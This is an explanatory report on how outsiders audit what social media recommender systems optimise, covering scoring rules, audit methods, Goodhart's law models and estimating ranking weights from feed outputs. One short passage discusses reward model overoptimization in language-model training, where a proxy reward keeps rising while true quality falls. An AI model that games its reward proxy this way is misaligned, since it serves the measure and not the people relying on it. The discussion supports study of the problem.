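# Auditing What Recommender Systems Optimise: External Tests of Ranking Objectives and of Over-Optimised Proxy Metrics

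## How feeds are ranked and what outsiders can see

A recommender system is software that selects items such as posts, videos or products from a large stock and orders them for a particular person. Amazon introduced the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies adopted the technique in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A large service now runs several at once. YouTube, for example, has one for its home page and another for the suggestions beside a video. Companies usually describe the aim as relevance or satisfaction, but the software ranks items by things a computer can count, mainly the clicks, replies and viewing time each item is predicted to draw. An audit is an attempt, usually by outside researchers or a regulator,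 to find out what the system favours in practice and whether that matches the company's account or the interests of its users.

The earliest social media feeds listed posts newest first. According to the think tank Brookings in *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms*, that order has two weaknesses. The number of posts grows while a reader's free time does not, and accounts that want a wide audience post constantly to stay at the top. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Auditors still use newest-first order as the baseline for measuring a ranking's effect. This baseline is not neutral, because it favours frequent posters and people in nearby time zones, as Howard, Neudert and colleagues noted in *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom.

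### From a request to an ordered feed

When a user opens the app, it requests a feed, and the service has to respond without noticeable delay. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the usual steps for producing a feed from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Before the request arrives, automated moderation filters have typically already removed items that break the platform's rules or flagged them for a lower rank. The results of this filtering are the same for every user, but all later steps depend on who requested the feed.

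The next stage is retrieval, also called candidate generation. A fast, rough procedure cuts the remaining items to a candidate pool, which Thorburn and colleagues estimate at about 500 items. YouTube narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's developer documentation. On a feed organised around followed accounts, the pool consists largely of what those accounts have posted since the user's last visit. Where a feed also draws on strangers' posts, a small model often chooses the candidates by approximating the larger model in the next stage with less computation. X, formerly Twitter, uses one source for posts from followed accounts and another for posts from everywhere else, according to the description it published with its feed code in January 2026.

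The larger model then predicts how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or keep watching. A formula combines these predictions into one score per item, and the system sorts the items by score. A final step, called re-ranking, adjusts the order based on the page as a whole. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many similar videos can appear close together. The user sees perhaps the top ten items.

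A change at any of these stages can alter the feed, and the results look much alike from outside. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and a retrieval model that searches for posts people read to the end. The ranking model reorders posts that X has already found, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* explained, while the retrieval model changes which posts are available to rank. X has not disclosed how much weight either model carries relative to likes and replies, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* cautioned that the announcement left unclear whether all users had the new models. When a post is missing from someone's feed, they can't tell from the screen whether a moderation filter removed it, it never entered the pool of posts to be ranked, it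 received a low prediction, or a penalty lowered its rank.

### The score

In simplified form, the scoring rule is:

s = d × Σ wₖ pₖ

Here s is the score of one item for one user at one moment. Each k is a behaviour, such as liking or replying, pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will do it on seeing the item, and wₖ is the number of points the platform gives that behaviour. The symbol Σ means adding up the products over all behaviours. The demotion factor d lowers an item's rank without removing it. A value of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and 0.5 halves it.

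The probabilities come from machine learning models that engineers train on past behaviour, with accurate prediction as the only target. In Narayanan's summary, the models predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. He put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. If a platform counts viewing time, it uses the expected number of minutes for that term instead of a probability. Terms can also measure things other than engagement, meaning users' observable behaviour towards an item. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists predicted answers to survey questions, and ratings of an item's toxicity or informativeness, among the ingredients that platforms combine.

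The weights reflect a judgement about how much each behaviour is worth, and more accurate predictions can't supply that judgement. Staff may set the weights by hand or have an algorithm search for values that raise a broader metric such as retention, the tendency of users to keep coming back. Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. A weight can also be negative, as it is for a click on Instagram's "See Fewer Posts Like This". Platforms also revise weights after a redesign, because a bigger like button, for example, draws more likes and each one then means less.

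Suppose a platform scores posts only on likes and replies, using invented numbers for illustration. Post A, a holiday photograph, has a like probability of 0.020 and a reply probability of 0.001. Post B, a jab at a rival political party, has a like probability of 0.008 and a reply probability of 0.005. A like always earns 1 point.

| Setting (invented numbers) | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
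|---|---|---|---|
| Reply weight 2, no demotion | 0.020 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.022 | 0.008 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.018 | A |
| Reply weight 4, no demotion | 0.020 + 4 × 0.001 = 0.024 | 0.008 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.028 | B |
| Reply weight 4, B demoted with d = 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.8 × 0.028 = 0.0224 | A |

Doubling the reply weight moves B to the top, although the posts and predictions are unchanged. If a harm classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to be abusive or misleading, then flags B, the penalty puts A back on top, as any d below about 0.86 would. Someone watching the screen sees A above B in both the first and third settings, and cannot tell from this pair of posts which rule is in force.

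Real formulas are longer and vary in form. The formula above applies penalties as a multiplier, while Thorburn and colleagues write them as extra terms inside the sum. Other systems have no fixed weights in the final step. Instead, as Moehring and colleagues describe, engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and train a neural network to predict the value of showing a given item to a given user. The engineers' judgement about what each behaviour is worth is then in the training data, so someone reading the ranking code could miss it.

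The audience a post loses is also not proportional to the size of the penalty. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network by resharing. Cutting each user's chance of seeing it by 10% hardly changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures are specific to his toy model, but the mechanism is fairly general, because a user who doesn't see a post can't reshare it.

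### Two gaps an audit can examine

A company's stated objective is what it publicly says its ranking aims to do. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook's ranking systems work to bring users "the content you care about". The operational objective is the scoring rule that actually orders the feed, including its weights, penalties and filters. Meta says Facebook's rule infers what people care about from thousands of signals, including what they like, comment on and watch.

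The third concept, quality, is the feed's actual value to the people who use it. Moehring and colleagues use a similar concept, "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that fit a person's considered, forward-looking preferences rather than impulsive ones. Others would also count the interests of creators or society. Nobody can observe quality directly, so an auditor has to choose a stand-in, such as a survey answer or an expert's rating, which may have its own faults.

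One gap lies between the stated and the operational objective. For example, a company may say that it ranks harmful posts lower even though d does not drop below 1 for those posts. The other gap lies between the operational objective and quality, because a feed that scores well by its own rule may not serve its users. A system can pass a test for one gap and fail a test for the other. X says openly that its final score is a weighted combination of predicted engagement, and a feed could match that description exactly and still disappoint its users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a case of this second gap on Twitter, where users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Conversely, a company might demote a kind of spam that its public description never mentions, which would improve the feed but leave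 the description incomplete.

An auditor can test the first gap only if the company's statement is specific enough to be false. Almost any feed could be said to show "content you care about". When Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, it said it aimed to show less material from media and brands and more from friends and family, which an outsider can count in a sample of feeds. For vaguer promises, the auditor has to decide what to count, and the company can then reply that it meant something else.

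### What outsiders can reach

Edelson (2025) writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that nearly everything about feeds except their final output is hidden from the public. Narayanan stresses how much people do know, since companies present their designs at academic and industry conferences. The two claims mostly concern different information, because the general architecture is public, while the current weights, the candidate pool and the effects on users mostly are not. Narayanan also says that the details engineers share with each other differ from those that matter to users and society.

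*Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes six methods for working around the hidden parts of these systems: scraping audits, user surveys, sock-puppet audits, crowd-sourced audits, API audits and code audits. They differ in how much access the company has to give.

A scraping audit needs only the platform's public interface. A program clicks and scrolls through pages and records what appears, which suits measurements such as the share of search results that contain a given term. Small changes to the site's layout can break the program. A user survey asks people what they have experienced on the platform. It can point to problems worth investigating, but memories are unreliable, and answers alone seldom show what caused an experience.

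A sock-puppet audit adds control over the input, because auditors run automated accounts that imitate a chosen kind of user and record what the platform shows them. This is the typical form of black-box access, in which an outsider supplies inputs and observes outputs without seeing code, model weights or data. The accounts are at best proxies for people. Howard and colleagues add that the work is slow, because auditors must create the accounts without triggering the platform's defences against fake ones and then design plausible behaviour for them.

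Auditors who collect data from real users need not question whether the viewer is realistic. In a crowd-sourced audit, volunteers report what they see or install a browser extension that captures it. In data donation, a related practice, they hand over their own platform records or captured feeds. When the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed the field in 2021, researchers had demonstrated crowd-sourced collection only on desktop computers, so results could miss what people saw on their phones.

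Programming interfaces, or APIs, let an outsider's software query the platform directly. This makes data collection easier and steadier than scraping does, but the company decides what data the API provides. With deeper access, to code and internal documents, a code audit can reveal what a system optimises, which auditors using the other five methods must infer. But it is a poor guide to outcomes, because codebases are huge, individual engineers rarely understand how all the parts work, and the effects depend on data that the code does not contain. More access therefore does not always bring more insight, since a sock-puppet audit may show what a feed delivers when a code audit does not.

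Live experiments are not on the six-part list, and they normally require the most cooperation. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to different versions of the ranking and compares the results. Howard and colleagues sort evaluation methods into observation, self-report and experiment, and say that experiments can show causes, while the other two mostly describe. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that makes pure observation hard to interpret. The system learns from people's responses to items it chose for them earlier, so a user's history mixes personal taste with the effects of past ranking. Knott and colleagues concluded that the best methods for studying effects on users are the ones companies use internally, and proposed using them to study questions of public interest.

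Regulators can combine several kinds of access. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which imposes transparency, risk and audit duties on online platforms, has widened what they may ask for. The Ada Lovelace Institute advises against relying on a technical audit alone, because an inspector also needs the company's written policies and interviews with staff about how they carry them out. Howard and colleagues estimate that academic work may lag two to five years behind developments inside the platforms, so a careful audit can appear after the company has replaced the system it describes.

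### Why engagement became the usual proxy

A company may want advertising income, contented users who return, and some civic good, but a computer can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show someone first. If that person quits the app in six months, the company will have made many changes by then and will have no good way to trace the departure to one of them, let alone to one post. Engagement can be measured immediately for every item, since the user either does something or scrolls past. Narayanan considers this immediate feedback the main advantage of engagement as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

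The amount of data available also affects which signals platforms use. Netflix at first ranked films by the star rating it expected a user to give, but most people rate few of the things they watch. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks and surveys because viewing records were orders of magnitude more plentiful. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves over half a million records, far more than the number of survey questions anyone would answer.

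These engineering reasons explain why platforms rely on behaviour of some kind, but they do not fully explain why platforms prefer clicks and viewing time to rarer signals such as long comments or changes to settings, which Moehring and colleagues consider better evidence of what a person wants. Moehring and colleagues attribute this preference partly to the business model. When people spend more time on a service funded by advertising, they see more advertisements and provide more data for targeting them, and managers reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

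Language models are starting to make it easier to collect stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Facebook users can now type what they would like to see more or less of, and Meta reports that recommendations change within the same session. Meta combines the typed request with what it has already inferred from the user's behaviour. A user who asks for fewer political arguments but keeps watching them to the end gives the system two conflicting signals, and the ranking rule determines how much each one counts.

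## Why a proxy stops tracking quality when it is optimised

Companies pick a proxy metric because it correlated with quality in past data. Once they rank by that metric, the ranking changes what people see and what creators post, and the correlation may not hold. The economist Charles Goodhart described this general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Keith Hoskin reformulated this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", the wording most people know as Goodhart's law, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*).

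Under either wording, quality can keep improving after the proxy stops correlating with it, or optimising the proxy can make quality worse. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people had been discussing under one name. The feed examples below are hypothetical.

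Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. A video's viewing time depends partly on how good it is and partly on accidents, such as a viewer leaving it playing in an empty room. Ranking by viewing time selects for both, so the top video is usually worse than its viewing time suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which its correlation with quality was observed. Suppose that among videos of two to ten minutes, longer viewing goes with greater satisfaction. A ranker that maximises viewing time may recommend eight-hour streams, which the original data did not cover and which people fall asleep to.

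In causal Goodhart, the platform's intervention breaks the correlation between the proxy and quality. For example, people may comment most on posts by close friends, and enjoy those posts because of the friendship. If the platform adds prompts that make commenting easier, comments go up but the friendships don't change, so people don't enjoy the posts any more than before.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. Creators who learn that replies raise a post's rank can include a deliberate mistake so that readers reply to correct it. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after the possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and residents bred the snakes to collect the reward.

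Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection among existing items alone, so an auditor could find them by re-ranking a stored pool of posts. Re-ranking would not show any adaptation by creators, because the stored posts cannot change.

### The simplest case: normal error

Let V be an item's value to the user, e the error, and M = V + e the proxy. Assume that V and e are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_e². Under these assumptions the best prediction of V from M is a straight line through zero, with slope Cov(V, M) / Var(M). The covariance of V with V + e is σ_V², because the error contributes nothing, and the variance of M is σ_V² + σ_e². Therefore:

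E[V | M = m] = m · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²)

With both variances equal to 1, the slope is one half, so an item's expected value is half its proxy score. Suppose a ranker picks the item with the highest proxy score out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, and M has a standard deviation of √2, so the chosen item's expected proxy score is about 4.6. Its expected value is about 2.3, compared with 0 for an item picked at random.

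| Items to choose from | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected value | Expected value if ranked by V itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The proxy increasingly overstates value as the pool grows, but value never falls. In this case harder optimisation is wasteful at worst, and selecting by the proxy always achieves 71% of what selecting with perfect knowledge of V would.

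*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct the overstated score. But the correction changes a feed's ranking only where some scores are noisier than others, as with a new post that few people have seen. If every item's error has the same variance, the correction shrinks every score by the same factor and the order stays the same.

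In the normal case, the correlation between M and V is 0.71 across the whole pool but only about 0.25 among the top 0.1% of items by proxy score, because those items barely differ in M. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this correlation goes to zero as the cut-off rises. An outside auditor who sees only recommended items could therefore find that engagement hardly predicts quality, even though ranking by the proxy had worked well.

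### Heavier tails and errors linked to harm

Extreme errors are very rare when a proxy's error is normally distributed and much more common when it follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error is normal. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top items.

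Majka and El-Mhamdi classify the outcomes by how expected value changes as the ranker selects for ever higher proxy scores. In the benign case, the proxy stops being informative among the top items, but expected value still rises towards its maximum, as in the table above. In the weak case, expected value stays below a limit that is lower than the maximum. In the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

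A few large errors can lower the expected value of the top-ranked item, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are again 100 items with unit variances, and one of them, chosen at random, has a headline that adds 10 points to its proxy score and nothing to its value. That item almost always wins, and its expected value is 0, compared with 1.8 for the winner without the headline. In a pool of 1,000 with ten such headlines, the winner is the best of those ten, and its expected value recovers to 1.1. If the errors follow a true power law, the expected value does not recover in this way, because a larger pool keeps producing larger errors.

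The strong case also requires large errors to come with low value. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's constructed example, value cannot drop below zero and the error has a heavy tail that stretches further for worse items. With their shape parameter set to 3, doubling the required proxy score cuts expected value to a quarter. They also found that a lighter error tail made value fall faster, so an auditor cannot estimate the harm from the weight of the tail alone. This is a single example, and nobody has shown that a real feed follows it.

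Errors linked to harm can reverse the result even when everything is normal. If V and e have covariance c, the earlier formula becomes:

E[V | M = m] = m · (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_e² + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than the error, which keeps the slope positive. Suppose instead that σ_V² is 1, σ_e² is 4 and c is −1.5, as might happen where worthless posts draw angry replies. The variance of M is still 2, so the best of 1,000 items still scores 4.6. But the slope is −0.25, so the winner's expected value is about −1.1, which is worse than a random pick. Someone who saw only the proxy scores could not distinguish this pool from the harmless one.

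A proxy can also fail without any random error, by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total utility is their sum, but limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality, starting from a chronological or random ranking that is strong on diversity and well-being. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The best possible feed scores 5 on each attribute, for a total utility of 20, of which the proxy counts 10. Maximising the proxy instead raises the two counted attributes to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so the proxy is higher than in the best feed, at 14.1, but total utility is lower, also at 14.1.

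### Users who act against their own preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, trace such errors to how users make decisions. They model a person as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and its preferences count as the person's real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the person automatically continues to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. In the model, the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

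Let v̄ be the average value of an item and W the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more, and a probability p that the item has hooked system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness, as with potato chips. Until system 2 has had enough, the person gains v̄ − W per item over an average of 1/(1 − q) items. System 1 then holds the person for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. Expected session length T and expected utility S are therefore:

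T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 foresees this and never opens the app. The table uses q = 0.5 and W = 1, and compares content of fixed value with content that gets more valuable as it gets more tempting.

| Moreishness p | Session length T | Utility if v̄ = 3 | Utility if v̄ = 2 + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
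| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, a platform that tracks session length sees the same steady improvement until the user suddenly leaves, even though utility falls from the start in one case and rises before it falls in the other. Longer sessions can also come with higher utility. For example, when p is 0 and v̄ is 3, raising q from 0.5 to two thirds lengthens the session from 2 items to 3 and raises utility from 4 to 6.

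Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. They also show that it can fail users who are not acting on impulse, for example by favouring a long series of instructional videos over one short video that would have been enough.

An outsider could test the model's predictions with some cooperation from users. Where moreishness is high, people should report spending more time than they wanted, and reminders to take a break should shorten sessions sharply. If p exceeds q, satisfaction should eventually fall as sessions lengthen. A platform might also see fewer people open the app but longer sessions among those who remain. If users reported no unwanted time and break reminders changed nothing, p would be close to zero and the impulse explanation would fail for that platform. The model leaves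 out habit formation, which could worsen the problem over months. It also treats the reflective self as the real one, which is a value judgement that behavioural data cannot refute.

### Clicks that hide how much people care

A platform can serve users badly, even when their preferences are consistent, if its metric doesn't measure how strongly they like what they choose. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items at a time. The user takes the better one or neither, and the platform counts a choice as engagement. Popular items have a fixed positive value. Niche items have a value of −1 to most users and a large positive value to a small fraction f, so that their average value is zero. If f is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to the users who like it.

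When f is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. If a popular item's value is 1, users shown two popular items already choose one of them about 84% of the time. Finding an enthusiast for a niche item can raise that user's rate only to 100%, however much they value the item, and the platform loses some engagement from everyone else while it searches for enthusiasts.

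Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts by showing one popular and one niche item, then shows only popular items if the user's choices suggest no taste for the niche. If the platform weights next-period engagement at 99% of current engagement, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. If the platform counts only current engagement, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%.

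The size of the gain depends on the strong assumption that, as f shrinks, the fewer people who benefit each gain more. It is reasonable to doubt that anyone values a niche video 99 times as much as a popular one. In simulations with other distributions of taste, the conflict appeared when few enough users liked niche items. The model also assumes that the metric does not capture enthusiasm. The problem shrinks if enthusiasts watch for longer or return more often and the platform counts that. A direct test would give randomly chosen new users a varied feed for a few weeks. The theory predicts slightly lower engagement and much higher ratings from a minority, so the absence of those higher ratings would be evidence against it.

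### Creators who respond to the ranking

The models above hold the supply of content fixed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses a game in which creators compete on engagement metrics and decide how much to invest in quality and how much in gaming tricks such as clickbait. At equilibrium, where no creator gains by changing strategy alone, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. It also produces less actual engagement than ranking by quality would. The average quality of what people consume can even fall as clickbait becomes harder to produce.

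These results show what can happen under the game's assumptions but don't estimate how often it happens. They would be irrelevant if creators hardly reacted to ranking changes, or if a lasting switch to quality-based ranking changed neither the mix of content nor engagement. An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to checking this, because the same creators usually supply both groups of users and have little reason to adapt to a rule that affects a small share of their audience.

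*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, August 2026) uses a simulation to partly test the idea that a proxy stops tracking quality when it is optimised. One language model ranked documents in six domains, including retail, news and debate. In each round, the researchers identified five features that distinguished the top 10%, and a second model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to match that profile. After 20 rounds, the correlation between matching the profile and quality, as judged by a third model, had fallen in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. The largest drop was in the web domain, from 0.202 to 0.095. When the documents were rewritten towards randomly chosen targets instead, the correlation barely changed in retail and debate. In news it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 when the rewriting followed the ranking.

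Average quality was almost unchanged in several domains and rose in retail, so the ranking signal became less informative without the documents getting worse overall. The creators and the judge were both software, and the experiment tested search-like ranking rather than a social feed.

### What to look for in a real feed

Research on language models provides a template for measuring over-optimisation. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" score from a separate model as the reference. As optimisation against the proxy reward model continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

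The shape of the curve is a useful hypothesis for feeds, but the location of the peak does not carry over. The experiments used a synthetic gold score that was available for every answer, and nobody has such a score for posts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also cautions against extrapolation because the models it tested were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which creators on social platforms already do.

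To draw the same curve for a feed, an auditor would vary the strength of optimisation, perhaps by changing the weight on predicted viewing time. At each setting, the auditor would record the proxy and an independent reference, such as a survey rating. The reference has to stay out of the ranking formula, or it becomes another target. The auditor would also need more than two settings. In the version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model where value rises with temptation, utility is 2 both when p is 0 and when p is 0.75, so comparing only those settings would miss that users are better off in between.

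An auditor who cannot control the ranking can still group a broad sample of items by proxy score and plot each group's average reference score. Independent normal errors produce a straight line. A line that flattens at high proxy scores suggests a heavy-tailed error, and one that turns down there suggests that the highest proxy scores go to harmful material. The sample has to include items that the ranker rejected, which outsiders seldom see.

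Timing helps to separate the causes. If ratings drop as soon as a ranking that optimises the proxy more strongly is applied to the same stored posts, creators' adaptation cannot be the cause. A decline over months suggests that creators are adapting or that users' habits are changing. In either case, surveys of current users can understate the damage, because the most dissatisfied people may already have left.

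### Whether moderate optimisation is safe

None of this shows that ranking by engagement is usually harmful. In the normally distributed case, picking the best of 1,000 items by a very noisy proxy yields a value of 2.3, compared with 0 for a random pick. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, utility also improves before it declines. The general reason, according to *Embedded Agency*, is that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and problems start when optimisation goes beyond what is typical. On this view, a platform with a decent proxy should use it but stop optimising early. Language-model developers already work this way. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the reward signal as at best a proxy and concludes that training needs regularisation, which limits how far the optimisation can go.

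Defenders and critics of engagement ranking mostly disagree about where real feeds are on the curve, and they can't work this out from a rising proxy. Optimising the proxy less strongly can also lower expected value. In the pool of 100 items with one deceptive headline, choosing at random among the ten highest-scoring items gives an expected value of about 1.1, while always taking the top item gives 0. But in the same pool without the headline, choosing at random among the top ten lowers expected value from 1.8 to 1.2.

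## What a feed's outputs can reveal about its objective

An outside auditor usually sees only the finished order of a feed and has to infer the ranking rule from it. Each pair of posts gives some information about that rule. In the earlier invented example, post A is a holiday photograph and post B is a political jab. If a like earns 1 point and a reply earns w points, B scores higher only when w is above 3. An auditor who knew both posts' predicted probabilities and saw B on top could conclude that a reply is worth more than three likes. Suppose the same feed places post C, with like and reply probabilities of 0.020 and 0.002, above post D, with 0.010 and 0.004. D would rank higher if w were above 5, so w must lie between 3 and 5.

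This inference is valid only if nothing else affects the order. If the reply weight w is actually 4 but a penalty on B has put A on top, the auditor will wrongly conclude that w is below 3.

### Estimating weights from many pairs

Auditors do not normally know the predicted probabilities. They can record features such as a post's age and its public counts of likes and replies, which match the platform's predictions only loosely, so posts that look alike may appear in different orders. A pairwise choice model allows for this by treating the order as partly random:

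P(i above j) = logistic(β · (xᵢ − xⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the list of measured features of post i, and β holds the weights to estimate. The dot product multiplies each feature difference by its weight and adds the results. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns this sum z into a probability, and a sum of 0 gives 50%. The log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), therefore equal the weighted sum. If two posts differ only by one unit in one feature, the log-odds equal that feature's weight.

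Suppose an auditor counts likes and replies in hundreds and collects 100 pairs of each kind below.

| Difference between the two posts (invented data) | Post with more is on top | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more likes, equal replies | 60 of 100 | ln(60/40) = 0.41 |
| 100 more replies, equal likes | 77 of 100 | ln(77/23) = 1.21 |

A reply seems to count about three times as much as a like. The auditor can also test the model on new data. A post with 100 more replies but 200 fewer likes than the post it is compared with has a weighted sum of 1.21 − 0.81 = 0.40, so it should rank higher about 60% of the time. If it ranks higher only 40% of the time in a large new sample, the weights do not simply add up as they do in the model.

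The estimate of three is very uncertain with 100 pairs of each kind, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to over 200. With 1,000 pairs of each kind and the same percentages, the interval runs from 2.2 to 4.4. The smaller sample is enough to show that replies outweigh likes, but not by how much. Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent, so they are probably too narrow when the same post appears in many pairs.

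An auditor who uses public counts also needs them to date from before the feed was assembled. A post at the top of many feeds collects more likes because more people see it, so a later count is partly a result of the ranking.

### Why many objectives fit the same feed

Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the order of a feed unchanged, as does any other change to the scores that keeps items in the same order. An auditor can therefore estimate only the ratios between weights. This limit remains when the feed chooses items partly at random. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a common rule in which the chance of recommending an item is proportional to exp(c × score), where a higher c makes the choice less random. Doubling c and halving every score gives the same probabilities.

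Correlated predictions create a different ambiguity. If a post's predicted shares are always half its predicted replies, a rule that gives replies 4 points and shares 0 produces the same scores as one that gives replies 2 points and shares 4. No amount of data from this feed can separate the two rules. When the correlation is high but imperfect, an auditor can separate them but needs more data. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two features means that an auditor needs about five times as many observations to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

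The hidden candidate pool can bias even the ratios. An auditor who records only the top ten posts will see a post with few replies only if something else raised its rank, such as a close friendship between its author and the user that the auditor doesn't know about. The recorded posts with few replies therefore tend to have hidden advantages, which makes replies appear to matter less than they do.

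When a neural network replaces fixed weights, the effect of predicted replies on ranking can depend on the topic, the user and the time of day. An estimated β is then an average over whichever pairs the auditor collected. If predicted replies raise political posts and lower family photographs, that average could be close to zero, and the auditor might report that predicted replies have no effect.

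### Which claims an outsider can test

An auditor can answer a narrower question without identifying the exact objective. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) use the term "version space" for the set of all models the company might be using that agree with every answer seen so far. Even if these models differ greatly, the auditor can settle a claim that is true of all of them or false of all of them. Yan and Zhang studied yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, but the idea also applies to feeds. In the noise-free example with four posts, every weight between 3 and 5 remains possible, so the auditor can confirm that a reply is worth more than a like, but not that it is worth exactly 4 likes.

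An outsider can test whether a signal affects a feed by changing that signal and keeping everything else the same. If it has an effect, the feed should change by more than the feeds of two identical accounts normally differ. Comparing two signals' effects in the same units shows whether one outweighs the other. An outsider can test in the same way whether a feed depends on a protected trait, such as gender. But the feed may depend on gender even if the company never uses it as an input, because viewing history can stand in for it. An outsider can therefore show more easily that feeds differ by gender than that the company's software uses gender as an input.

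Outputs alone cannot establish what a company intends. If angry posts rise to the top, engineers may have wanted to promote anger, or they may have rewarded replies without noticing that angry posts attract them. Both explanations can fit the same feed, so choosing between them requires internal documents or testimony. Outputs can prove that a specific formula for the objective is wrong, but they cannot prove that one is exactly right, because other formulas will always fit the same observations.

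### A test for feeds that should not differ

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed a test for rules requiring a platform to treat two kinds of user alike. One of their examples is a rule that the articles a user sees giving medical advice on COVID-19 should not depend on whether the user leans left or right. The auditor describes two hypothetical users who differ only in political leaning, runs the platform's algorithm on both and compares the resulting feeds. The test requires only black-box access and no data about real users.

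Two feeds will rarely be identical, so the test needs a definition of "similar". Cen and Shah count two feeds as similar if nobody could confidently tell, from the choices a person makes after reading one of them, which one they had read. The auditor cannot observe those choices, so they instead consider the hypothetical reader whom a feed would influence most. Cen and Shah call this reader the "most gullible user", who has no prior opinions and believes whatever the feed suggests. If the two feeds would leave even this reader with nearly the same beliefs, other people's decisions should not reveal which feed they read.

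The procedure treats the m items in a feed as random draws from a distribution with r unknown parameters, written θ. In the simplest case, θ is a single number, such as the share of articles from right-leaning outlets. The auditor estimates θ from each feed, using the unbiased estimator with the lowest variance, and fails the platform if:

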